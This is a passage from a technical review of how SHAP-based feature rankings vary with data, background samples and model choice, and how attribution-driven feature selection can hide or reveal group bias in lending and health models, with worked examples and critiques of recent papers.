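Here $P_{0j}$ is the share of samples in which feature $j$ scored exactly zero, $m_j$ is the median of its other scores and $s_j$ is the standard deviation. A feature that scores about 10 every time with a standard deviation of 2 gets 50. A feature that scores zero in a fifth of the samples and otherwise scores about 12, with a standard deviation of 8, gets 14.4 despite its higher typical score.

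RoSHAP was tested on 600 simulated cases with 1,000 features, ten of them useful. It ranked eight of the ten in its top 12 with either 1,000 or ten bootstrap samples, but the lowest-ranked useful feature came 85th with 1,000 samples and 317th with ten. A single SHAP ranking put five useful features in its top 12 according to the paper's table, or four according to its text, and gave the feature with the strongest effect a score of zero. That run looks unrepresentative, because the feature never scored zero in the 1,000 bootstrap samples. RoSHAP's advantage was smaller on real data. For one chemical dataset, all the methods chose features that predicted about equally well.

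An older approach, stability selection, counts how often a feature makes the list. Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced it in 2010. The analyst draws many random halves of the data, runs the whole selection procedure on each, and keeps the features that appear in at least a share $\pi$ of the lists, say 80%. If each list has $q$ features on average, the expected number of useless features kept is at most

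$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}.$$

With 1,000 features, lists of 20 and a threshold of 80%, the bound on the expected number of useless features selected is 0.67. With the 16 Rwandan features and lists of ten, it is 10.4, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. The bound also assumes that the procedure is equally likely to pick any useless feature. SHAP rankings from random forests violate this assumption because they favour features with many distinct values.

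Both methods can discard a pair of near-copies. If half the lists include BMI and the other half include weight, each appears 50% of the time and misses the 80% threshold, even though every list includes one of them. The same can happen with RoSHAP. If BMI scores 10 in half the samples and 0 in the others, its RoSHAP score is 10, while an unrelated feature that scores about 6 in every sample, with a standard deviation of 1, gets 36. Analysts can avoid this by first grouping highly correlated features, then counting how often any member of the group appears.

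### Different background data

Changing only the background data can reverse a feature ranking, and each ranking is correct for its own background. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses a model that adds up its four inputs, and explains a case whose inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against a background of zeros, the SHAP values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the fourth feature ranks first. Against 100 random cases with values between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93, so the first feature ranks first by absolute value.

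Feature rankings also change when the background sample is redrawn from the same population. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, trained one neural network to predict deaths in intensive care, then ranked its features 100 times with different random background samples. To compare two rankings, they split each into quarters and averaged the Jaccard index of the matching quarters. The average rose from 0.868 with 100 background patients to 0.924 with 1,000. A stricter score, which counts how often neighbouring features keep their exact order, rose from 0.432 to 0.644.

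Each ranking averaged SHAP values over 13,476 patients, but noise remained because all those patients shared the same background sample, and an unusual sample shifts the scores for everyone. The upper-middle quarter of the ranking was the least stable, with a Jaccard index of 0.787 at 100 background patients, compared with 0.903 for the top quarter and 0.950 for the bottom. This matters for feature selection because the cut-off often falls in the middle. Yuan and colleagues recommend using the largest practical background sample, since computing time grows only in proportion to its size.

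In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied "explanation multiplicity", where one method gives several different explanations of the same prediction. To separate the causes, they changed either the seed that trains the model or the seed that draws the background sample, and held the other fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on small datasets, and background sampling on large ones.

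Background sampling alone made a large difference to the top features. Hwang and colleagues explained each prediction of a neural network five times, with 100 random background cases each time. In 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, the top three features differed more than would be expected between two lightly shuffled copies of one ranking. When they measured the numerical distance between the SHAP values instead, almost no comparison exceeded the reference level for that measure. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, even the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons. Only 6.7% of those borrowers fell seriously behind on their payments, so most predicted risks are probably low and the SHAP values probably close together, which would make their order easy to change. On two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same about 96% of the time.

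SHAP's approximation contributed little to most of these results. Hwang and colleagues let KernelSHAP evaluate up to 1,024 subsets, enough to cover every subset in the three datasets with ten or fewer features. Their fourth dataset has 16 features and 65,536 subsets, so its SHAP estimates also depended on which subsets KernelSHAP sampled. For tree models, interventional TreeSHAP removes this source of variation because it is exact for a given background sample.

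A more stable background isn't always better. Some analysts replace the random sample with the centres of 100 clusters, which hardly vary between runs. Hwang and colleagues compared explanations from both kinds of background with benchmark explanations that used all the training data as background. For a decision tree on the borrower data, the top three features differed from the benchmark by more than the reference level in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres, but in only 6% with random samples.

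### Equally accurate models with different rankings

Retraining can change a ranking because many different models fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as all the models whose expected loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of a reference model:

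$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f,Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}},Z) + \varepsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration and $Z$ is a random case. They then report the range of a feature's importance over the whole set in place of one number.

The range can be very wide for correlated features. Suppose BMI and weight, both in standard units, correlate at 0.9, and the outcome is their average plus noise with variance 1. A model that predicts $a \times \text{BMI} + (1-a) \times \text{weight}$ has a mean squared error of $1 + 0.2(a - \tfrac12)^2$. The error is 1 at the best choice, $a = \tfrac12$, and 1.05 if the model uses only one of the features. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, every model with $a$ from 0 to 1 is in the Rashomon set, and the mean absolute SHAP of either feature can be anything from 0 to 0.8.

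Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, plot each good model as a point whose coordinates are the importance of every feature. Unlike the separate ranges, this plot shows that BMI matters little only in models that rely on weight. In one of their other examples, which uses criminal justice data, importance also changed dramatically between models of about equal accuracy. The ranges also depend on the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), one feature's importance ran from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models for one bootstrap sample, and from 0.33 to 0.36 for another.

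In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking method can guarantee rankings that are faithful (they match the model they explain), stable (they stay the same after retraining) and complete (they order every pair of features). Suppose that one good model relies more on BMI and another relies more on weight. A faithful and complete ranking must put BMI above weight for the first model and below it for the second, so it can't be stable. A computer has checked the proof. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

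One solution is to stop ranking every pair of features and report some as tied. The analyst trains $M$ models with different seeds and computes, for each pair of features, the average gap $\Delta$ between their scores and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of that gap. If $\Delta$ is less than $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, the two features count as tied. With 25 models, a gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is 0.031, so the features are tied. Ordering them correctly 95% of the time would take $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, or 44. The result applies only to this training set, since all the models use the same patients and another sample might reverse the order.

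### First-mover bias

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, a companion paper by the same team, proposes a reason why boosted trees are especially unstable. Each tree fits the errors left by the trees before it. When BMI and weight carry almost the same information, the first tree's choice between them is nearly arbitrary. If it splits on BMI, the remaining errors slightly favour BMI, so later trees tend to split on BMI too. After hundreds of trees, BMI has most of the splits and SHAP credit. With another seed, weight might have been used first and kept the advantage.

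The paper's worked example supports this only weakly. Feature $A$ determines the outcome, apart from noise, and feature $B$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $A$. The model grows in small steps, each a regression on one feature, and the gain from a feature is its squared covariance with the remaining error. After a first step on $A$, the gain from $A$ is $1/0.9^2 \approx 1.23$ times the gain from $B$, so the second step chooses $A$ again. But the ratio was the same before the first step, because $A$ is the better predictor.

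If the outcome is the average of $A$ and $B$ plus noise, the algebra gives the opposite result. With a learning rate of 0.1, a first step on $A$ leaves gains of 0.731 for $A$ and 0.747 for $B$, so the next step chooses $B$. According to the paper, linear boosting alternates between $A$ and $B$ in this case. The paper attributes the bias in real boosted trees to factors the example leaves out, such as splits at thresholds, trees with several levels and the random subset of features that each tree may use.

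Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. Adding trees to a single model increased one feature's share of the attribution within its group. Dividing the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaging their SHAP values kept that share flat.

### Averaging over many models

The team's remedy is DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP):

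1. Train 200 boosted-tree models with random settings, letting each tree use only 10% to 50% of the features so that different models rely on different members of a correlated group.
2. Keep the models that score close to the best one on validation data.
3. From these, choose up to 30 models with gain importances as different from one another as possible.
4. Compute each model's interventional SHAP values on separate explanation data and average them, case by case and feature by feature.
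5. Check how much the SHAP values for each feature vary between the models.

Seed averaging is simpler. It trains 30 models with identical settings and different seeds, then averages their SHAP values.

The team tested both on simulated data with 5,000 cases and 50 features in ten correlated groups, generating new data for each of 50 repetitions. They also used a real dataset of 30 measurements from breast tumour images, in which 21 pairs of features correlate above 0.9. For that dataset they kept the data fixed and repeated only the training. Stability is the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from different repetitions:

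| Method | Simulation, no correlation | Simulation, correlation 0.9 | Breast cancer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large model, about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | not reported |
| Best of 30 models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.376 |
| Seed averaging | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.862 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.925 |

On the breast cancer data, an analyst who retrained the usual way on the same patients would get a largely different feature ranking. Searching harder for the best model didn't help, since the best of 200 models had a stability of only 0.339.

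The differences between methods in the simulation look small because Spearman's correlation covers all 50 features, and the groups differ enough in importance that every method gets most of the order right. The methods differ much more in how consistently they pick the top five features. The top-five lists from different repetitions had an average overlap of 0.92 with seed averaging, 0.86 with DASH and only 0.55 with the best single model. A random forest had an overall stability of 0.978, as high as DASH's, but its top-five lists overlapped by just 0.375.

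The large single model is weaker evidence for first-mover bias than the team suggests. It was already the least stable method when the features were uncorrelated and the bias couldn't occur, so nearly half of its gap in stability to DASH at a correlation of 0.9 has some other cause. It also predicted worse than the other models, which suggests that its later trees may have fitted noise.

DASH's elaborate selection step seems to matter little for stability. Choosing 30 models at random from those that passed step 2 gave a stability of 0.976 in the simulation and 0.919 on the breast cancer data, where an ordinary random forest reached 0.922. Varying the settings does seem to help more than varying only the seeds, both on the breast cancer data and in a simulation with curved effects and interactions. In that simulation, at a correlation of 0.9, DASH scored 0.887 and seed averaging 0.857. On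 the California housing data, where correlations are milder, the best single model already scored 0.969, not significantly different from DASH's 0.978.

Averaging over models can't remove the instability that comes from the sample of patients. In a simulation, researchers combined each of seven data samples with each of seven model seeds and measured how much of the variation in the scores came from each source. For the best single model, the data sample accounted for 37.6% of the variation and the choice of model for 40.6%. DASH, which averages over models, cut the variation due to the choice of model by 86%, but the variation due to the data by only 31%. The data sample then accounted for 73.6% of the remaining variation.

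### One explanation of an ensemble

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, give what looks like the opposite advice. They recommend averaging the predictions of many models and explaining the result as one model, because the average usually predicts better than its members. For LOCO and SAGE, they prove that the error in the importance scores depends mainly on how far the model falls short of the best possible predictions. Averaging the members' scores leaves that error in place, while averaging their predictions reduces it. For LOCO with squared error, the remaining share is about

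$$r + \frac{1-r}{B},$$

where $B$ is the number of models and $r$ is the correlation between their outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the error falls to 55%.

Paillard and colleagues compared computing importance scores on an averaged model with averaging the scores of its separate members. They predicted BMI from blood proteins in 46,382 people from the UK Biobank health study. An average of ten boosted-tree models explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for a typical member. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) scores from the averaged model showed clear importance for two proteins related to insulin. The average of the members' LOCO scores didn't, because its error bars for those proteins largely overlapped zero. The two approaches are almost equivalent for permutation importance, and Paillard and colleagues don't analyse mean absolute SHAP.

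The disagreement with DASH is smaller than it looks. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) points out that Shapley values are linear, so the SHAP values of an averaged model are the averages of its members' SHAP values, as long as the members share background data. DASH averages the SHAP values before taking absolute values, so it gives the same scores as explaining one model that averages the members' raw outputs. The single ensemble that the DASH team found unstable (0.956) was one boosted model with 2,000 trees, not an average of separate models.

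For feature selection, it is better to average SHAP values across models before taking absolute values. The short program in *The Attribution Impossibility* does the reverse, computing each model's mean absolute SHAP and then averaging across models. Suppose a useless feature raises a prediction by one point in one model and lowers it by one point in another. Averaging the SHAP values first gives 0, while averaging the absolute values gives 1.

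### When instability matters

Instability may do no harm if the analyst only wants accurate predictions. If some runs choose BMI and others choose weight, the two feature sets will probably predict about equally well, and the analyst can check this by scoring both on held-out data. If the scores differ, the procedure is sometimes missing useful features and needs more data or more averaging.

Instability matters much more when people act on the list itself. A laboratory that follows up the top three leukaemia genes would run different experiments depending on how someone had split 72 patients, and the next sample might not support a paper's claims about those genes. Unstable lists have also complicated the search for clinical predictors. Two equally accurate lists can take different amounts of a health worker's time, because BMI requires a height measurement and weight doesn't. Swapping income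 for postcode may leave a credit model's accuracy unchanged but alter which groups it disadvantages.

In these cases it is more honest to report that BMI and weight are interchangeable than to pick the one that ranked higher. The choice can then depend on cost, fairness or medical knowledge, which the ranking leaves out.

### Stable rankings can be wrong

A stable selection procedure can still choose the wrong features. For example, always picking the first ten in alphabetical order is perfectly stable. The same problem is harder to spot in sensible methods. In Wallsberger and colleagues' tests of logistic regression with five cases per feature, a greedy search that adds one feature at a time had an excellent stability score of 0.88, the highest of the four methods, but none of the four consistently found the correct features.

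More data and more averaging can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. The redundant feature $Z$ in the earlier example would rank first by Shapley value in every large sample. Averaging can even raise the score of a useless feature. In one DASH simulation, the outcome depended on one feature, and a second feature was correlated with the first but had no effect of its own. Every method ranked the two in the same order in all 50 repetitions, for a stability of 1.000. At a correlation of 0.9, the useless feature received 6.8% of the credit from the best single model, 7.4% from seed averaging and 8.9% from DASH, so a 5% cutoff would have kept it under all three methods. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%.

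## How selection by attribution can hide group bias

Two lists of features can predict loan defaults equally well and still lead a bank to turn down different people. A SHAP ranking doesn't show this difference because it averages over all applicants. Selection can also make group bias harder to find later, because the analyst often drops the column that records ethnicity or sex.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that the law restricts as a ground for decisions. Bias checks often compare a model's decisions between groups. The disparate-impact ratio divides the rate of favourable decisions in the disadvantaged group by the rate in the other group, and US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The equal-opportunity difference is the difference between the two groups' rates among people who merited the favourable decision, such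 as borrowers who would repay. Neither measure proves wrongdoing. ACPR (2026), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, distinguishes disparity from bias and discrimination, and notes that calling a disparity discriminatory requires a judgement about norms and context.

### A proxy and a score of zero

Suppose two equally large groups apply for loans. The bank's model does not use group membership, but it adds 0.2 to the score of everyone who lives in certain postcodes. In group A, 90% of applicants live there, and in group B, 10% do. The groups are alike in every other way. Postcode then adds 0.18 to the average score in group A and 0.02 in group B, a gap of 0.16. If the score is the probability of getting the loan and everything else contributes 0.4 on average, the approval rates are 58% and 42%, and the disparate-impact ratio is 0.72.

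Group membership has an interventional SHAP value of exactly zero for every applicant, because changing it never changes the score. An analyst who ranks features by these values will drop that column first, and the gap between groups will remain. Leaving out the protected attribute is usually called *fairness through unawareness*. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that this approach falls short because the remaining features can carry the same information.

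Observational SHAP gives a different answer. Learning that someone belongs to group A raises the expected score by 0.08 if the postcode is still unknown and by nothing if it is known, so group membership gets the average, 0.04. These are the mean absolute values:

| Feature | Interventional SHAP | Observational SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Group membership | 0 | 0.04 |
| Postcode | 0.10 | 0.068 |

The zero correctly describes the model. Interventional SHAP gives all the credit to postcodes, and a lender who wants to close the gap has to change how the model treats them. Observational SHAP reveals the proxy to a regulator, but it would give group membership the same 0.04 if the extra 0.2 came from a steady job that really helps people repay. It therefore doesn't show whether the reason for the gap is acceptable.

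Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for observational SHAP with an experiment on US census data. They trained a neural network to predict who earns more than $50,000, then a second network that made the same prediction for 98.5% of people but had an interventional SHAP value of zero for sex. Observational SHAP gave similar explanations for both networks. In another of their experiments, TreeSHAP roughly matched the interventional values. Its path-dependent version is therefore poor at detecting proxies, and it returns zero for any column that no tree splits on.

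*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that keeps the interventional approach but restricts it to realistic combinations of features. This helps prevent scores from depending on people who could not exist. It should make no difference in the loan example, because applicants from both groups live in both kinds of postcode.

In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) report a similar pattern in real data. They trained a small neural network on census incomes from 1994, with race among the inputs. Race had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education, yet the ratio between racial groups' rates of favourable predictions was 0.564. They attribute this to proxies, which is plausible. But their tool splits every attribute into two groups, which they admit doesn't suit attributes with more than two values, and race has five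 categories in these data. They also calculated the figures from only 500 people. About 85% of the people in this dataset are white, so the low score for race may partly reflect averaging.

### A feature that matters to one person in twenty

Averaging lowers the rank of features that strongly affect predictions for only a few people, like the rare symptom in the background section. The people who lose out when such features are dropped may belong to the same group. Suppose a blood test has an absolute SHAP value of 0.8 for the 5% of patients with a certain inherited condition and zero for everyone else. Its mean absolute value is 0.04, so a cut-off of 0.05 removes it.

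The effect can be large for those patients. If the SHAP values are in log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression and most boosted trees add up feature effects, losing a contribution of +0.8 lowers a predicted risk of 50% to 31%. An overall check after refitting may miss this. If the patients' true risk is 50%, their average logistic loss rises from 0.693 to 0.771, but the average over all patients rises by only 0.004.

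If the analyst can name the groups, they can compute mean absolute SHAP separately for each one, which gives 0.8 for the patients with the condition. For groups nobody has thought of, they can rank features by a high percentile of their absolute SHAP values instead of the mean. The 97th percentile here is 0.8. This ranking also promotes noise features with occasional large values, so any feature it adds needs to be checked on held-out data.

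Most evidence on how feature selection affects groups comes from ordinary filters rather than SHAP. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how the equal-opportunity gap changed in six datasets after a filter removed up to half of the features. The gap grew by 0.02 to 0.05 in four datasets, stayed the same in one and shrank by 0.02 in another. Removing the protected attribute itself narrowed the gap by 0.02 to 0.09 in five datasets and widened it by 0.05 in the smallest, which covers 297 heart patients.

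These changes are modest, but their direction may depend on facts that can't be determined from the data. Monjezi and colleagues also simulated datasets from causal graphs, diagrams showing which features influence others. Several graphs can fit the same data equally well. In the census data, an arrow could run from gender to occupation or the other way round. For two graphs that differed in a single arrow, the same filter widened the gap by 0.23 in data from one and narrowed it by 0.08 in data from the other. These figures are extremes, because their software searched for the pairs of graphs with the most contradictory results.

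Removing even an unreliable feature can harm a group. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, studied features that correlate with the outcome only because of how people collected the data. In linear models with more features than cases, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and removing one feature changes which set the training procedure finds. They show that this can lower accuracy, unequally across groups, even in data where the feature and the outcome are balanced.

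Accuracy and fairness can also fall together. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) trained four kinds of model on four datasets, adding features step by step and leaving out the protected attribute. Estimated total unfairness, the sum of two measures, closely followed the models' mean squared error. An analyst who drops useful features to shorten the list should therefore expect to lose some fairness as well as accuracy, although the total doesn't show which group is affected.

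### Outcomes that already contain the bias

SHAP ranks features by how much a model relies on them to predict the recorded outcome. If that outcome is biased, the features that reflect the bias help predict it, so selection keeps them.

In a well-known case, a widely used algorithm underestimated the health needs of Black patients, according to KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026). Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues traced the problem to the outcome the algorithm predicted, which was the cost of a patient's care. Hospitals used this prediction to judge how much help a patient needed. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm predicted lower costs for Black patients.

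Suppose that two groups of patients are the same size and equally ill. In each group, patients have between zero and four chronic illnesses, with each number equally common. A hospital spends $3,000 a year on each patient plus $1,000 for every illness, but $2,000 less on each patient in group B, who have worse access to care. Postcode identifies the group. A perfect model of spending would give the number of illnesses a mean absolute SHAP value of $1,200 and postcode $1,000, so feature selection would probably keep both. If the hospital offers extra help to everyone with predicted costs of at least $5,000, patients in group A need two illnesses to qualify and patients in group B need four.

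Without the postcode, the model would rank patients by illness alone, as the hospital wanted. But its predictions would be wrong by $1,000 for everyone, so any comparison on held-out data would favour keeping the postcode. Loss-based scores, leave-one-out refitting and nested cross-validation would all support the same wrong choice because they use the same recorded costs. Selection would also remove features that reveal unmet need, such as untreated high blood pressure, because untreated illness generates no spending.

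### Choosing among equally accurate models

Equally accurate models can rank correlated features differently, so whether a proxy looks important can depend on which model is chosen. Caraker and colleagues apply this to fairness audits. Suppose that postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, income isn't, and the two are strongly correlated and about equally predictive. One training run might rank postcode third, and another with a different random seed might rank it eighth, with income third. For such pairs, they compare auditing one model to flipping a coin. With three protected attributes, each with such an unstable proxy, the chance of getting all three right is one in eight if the errors are independent. They recommend auditing the average of many models instead.

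That remedy suits an auditor who wants to know what models of this type tend to rely on. But a bank's customers deal with the one model the bank has deployed, and if that model uses postcode more heavily than its alternatives do, an average over them will understate the problem.

A feature's SHAP rank also depends on how analysts encode it. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that dividing age into different ranges could move it by as many as 20 places, and that grouping racial categories differently often moved race by three to five places.

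People can also exploit this freedom deliberately. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) use the title term for searching through defensible models until one gives the explanation the analyst wants. On 23 public datasets, they compared a standard random forest with more accurate models. In about a third of the datasets, the forest's top feature fell out of the top three in nearly all the more accurate models, while in another third it stayed in the top three in every such model they found. Datasets with a lot of redundant information were the most vulnerable. Some of the movement may be noise, because they estimated SHAP values from only 50 background cases and 100 test cases.

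Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can also be built to deceive. It can rely entirely on race for real people while race gets no credit in its interventional SHAP values, because it exploits the impossible combinations of features described earlier. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues compare such models to cars that cheat in emissions tests.

An auditor is better protected by looking at the model's decisions. The disparate-impact ratio is calculated from its decisions on real applicants, so a flattering explanation can't change it. An auditor can also ask the analyst to report the rankings from every model they tried.

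### Twenty thousand loan applications

Leaving protected attributes out of a model can do little to prevent group bias. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) studied 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a 12-month default rate of 15.2%. A logistic regression without the sensitive attributes had an AUROC of 0.734 and a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67 for a marginalised group defined by ethnicity and socioeconomic position. The equal-opportunity difference was −0.165, meaning that good borrowers in that group were 16.5 percentage points less likely to get a favourable decision. A neural network was more accurate (AUROC 0.792) but more unequal (disparate-impact ratio 0.58).

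Alcarva then tried several remedies. Reweighing gives each training case a weight, so that group and outcome appear unrelated in the weighted data. It raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUROC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second model that predicts an applicant's group from the first model's predictions. It reached a ratio of 0.84 with an AUROC of 0.765, still higher than the plain logistic regression's. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume.

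The group is defined by socioeconomic position, which may affect people's ability to repay, so part of the disparity in the first ratio could reflect real differences in risk. This objection applies less to the equal-opportunity difference, which compares only applicants who were good risks. One lender's data can't establish how large the gap usually is, but Microsoft (2020) reported a similar result for another set of loan applications. A model that didn't use sex as an input still produced an 8-point gap between men and women in adverse outcomes, and mitigation software cut the gap to 1 point with no statistically significant cost to the lender.

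Bias mitigation can make an earlier feature ranking outdated. *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared SHAP rankings before and after mitigation on three datasets. For a neural network that predicted urinary tract infections, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.75 for non-Black patients and 0.57 for Black patients, while logistic regression rankings barely changed. Analysts who use a flexible model should therefore rank the features again after mitigation, separately for each group.

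### Dividing a gap among the features

SHAP can also help to find the source of a disparity. Because SHAP values always add up to the total, the gap between two groups' average predictions splits exactly among the features:

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid B] = \sum_i \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid B]\bigr).$$

In the loan example, postcode has an average interventional SHAP value of +0.08 in group A and −0.08 in group B, so it accounts for the whole gap of 0.16. Group membership gets zero, but this no longer hides the bias, because the averages show the full effect of its proxy, postcode. Calculating these averages requires the group column, although running the model doesn't.

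The total is also hard to fake. A model built to produce misleading SHAP values can shift credit from one feature to another, but the values must still add up to its actual predictions for real people, so the gap remains visible.

Contributions from different features can cancel out. Suppose the bank's model also adds 0.2 for a job type held by 90% of group B and 10% of group A. Postcode contributes +0.16 to the gap between the groups' average scores, which would look like a serious problem on its own, but job type contributes −0.16, so the total gap is zero. According to *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), a SHAP decomposition of this kind is neither sufficient nor necessary to prove that a model gives both groups the same distribution of predictions. Groups with equal averages can still have different distributions. If everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.1 and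 half 0.9, the averages are equal, but a cut-off of 0.6 approves half of group B and nobody in group A.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a test for differences that cancel out. It trains a second classifier, the inspector, to guess a person's group from the SHAP values of the model's features. If the inspector does better than chance, the model is treating the groups differently in some way, even if both get the same approval rate. In the loan example, the inspector would be right 90% of the time from the postcode's SHAP values alone. It would be just as accurate if the model added 0.002 for the postcode instead of 0.2, although the gap would then be only 0.0016, too small for any applicant to notice. The inspector can detect unequal treatment, but the size of the difference has to be measured separately.

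A decision-maker may accept the reasons for some differences between groups. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) measures the gap between people who have the same values of permitted features, such as applicants with the same credit history, and divides that gap among the model's features. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) adds that dividing a gap among features ignores how they influence one another, and describes a method that divides it among causal paths instead.

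### Letting causes go first

Asymmetric Shapley values build causal knowledge into the Shapley formula. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the analyst give some orders of joining more weight than others:

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(S_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_{\pi,i})\bigr].$$

Here $\pi$ is an order, $w(\pi)$ its weight and $S_{\pi,i}$ the set of features that join before $i$. The resulting attributions satisfy every Shapley axiom except symmetry. Since sex comes before education and occupation in a person's life, the analyst can allow only the orders in which sex joins before them. Frye, Rowat and Feige fill in absent features observationally, because the method has to account for how features vary together.

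In the loan example, if group membership joins first, it gets +0.08 for everyone in group A and −0.08 for everyone in group B, which is the entire gap. Ordinary observational SHAP instead splits the gap equally between group membership and postcode.

Their census example shows how much this can change a ranking. In calculating the asymmetric Shapley values, they added age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model uses directly. The asymmetric values credited sex with about 3% of the model's accuracy. The model was right 85% of the time, compared with 76% for always guessing the larger class.

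The order can also be reversed. Frye, Rowat and Feige discuss college admissions, where men and women may apply to departments that differ in how competitive they are. An analyst who considers choice of department an acceptable reason for a difference adds it before gender, and any credit left for gender is unresolved discrimination. In the loan example, treating the postcode as an acceptable reason reduces the score of group membership from 0.08 to zero. The formula doesn't determine whether a postcode is an acceptable reason, so a bank that uses the formula should publish that choice with the result.

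### Building fairness into the ranking

Other methods change which features the analyst keeps. Vellaichamy, Sharma and colleagues at J.P. Morgan (*Context-aware SHAP for responsible feature selection*, 2024) compute SHAP values for members of the protected group against a background of people outside it. They rank the features by mean absolute SHAP value and treat the lowest-ranked as the best to keep for fairness. They then combine this ranking with others for performance and robustness, using weights the analyst sets.

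Taking absolute values before averaging weakens the method. For group B in the loan example, against a background of group A, postcode gets a mean absolute value of 0.164. Suppose that savings add 0.4 to the score and half of each group has them. Savings contribute nothing to the gap, but their mean absolute value is 0.2, so the fairness ranking would drop them before postcode. Averaging the signed values first and then taking the absolute value would give postcode 0.16 and savings zero.

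The method could also remove the features that a group needs most. If the blood test described earlier is informative only for members of the protected group, its SHAP values are large for them, so the fairness ranking puts it near the top of the list for removal. The performance ranking may prevent its removal, but only if it gives the test enough weight.

Openja, Laberge and Khomh (2023), in *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning*, measure a feature's bias separately from its importance. To measure bias, they swap the feature's values and see how far the distribution of predictions shifts. They use SHAP to judge how much the model needs the feature. In their tests on four datasets, removing features that induced bias but mattered little to the model improved fairness. A person still has to decide what to do with a feature that scores high on both, as postcode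 would in the loan example.

*Fairness-Aware Learning with Prejudice Free Representations* (2020) repeatedly removes the features that reveal the protected attribute. In census data it flagged mostly native country as a proxy for race, as expected, and weekly working hours as a proxy for sex, which an analyst might have missed. But working hours are also legitimately related to income. *FairSHAP* (2025) uses Shapley values to find the individual entries in the training data that drive unequal treatment, and replaces them with those of a matched person instead of deleting whole columns.

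A single feature's score can't show whether keeping it makes a model fairer, because the effect depends on which other features the model uses. In the loan example, adding job type to a model that uses postcode closes the gap in average scores, while adding it to a model without postcode opens a gap of 0.16 in favour of group B. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves a related result for a fairness measure based on error rates. For any feature that meets some mild conditions, there are data in which adding it to one set of features makes the most accurate model fairer, while adding it to another set makes the most accurate model less fair. Analysts therefore have to compare complete feature lists.

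### Auditing by group

An audit by group compares a model's decisions and errors across groups of held-out people, so it needs a column that records each person's group. That column can stay in the audit data even if the model never uses it.

Hwang, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury*, followed 96 people with unstable ankles for two years. They used 14 features, including sex, and nested cross-validation. Their main model had an AUROC of 0.807 overall, 0.775 in women and 0.767 in men. The SHAP rankings for women and men were also similar, so these results don't suggest a sex bias.

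With one cut-off for everybody, the model caught 26 of the 28 men who were reinjured but only 8 of the 13 women. The reported rates also imply that it wrongly flagged 13 of the 21 men who were not reinjured and 8 of the 34 women. Men had twice the reinjury rate of women and sex was one of the strongest features, so men's scores were generally higher. The gap between the sexes was larger for false alarms than for detection, at 0.384. With a separate cut-off for each sex, the larger of the two gaps was 0.164, but its 95% interval is wide (0.044 to 0.431) because so few women were reinjured. A clinic can use separate cut-offs, but fair-lending law may forbid a bank from doing so.

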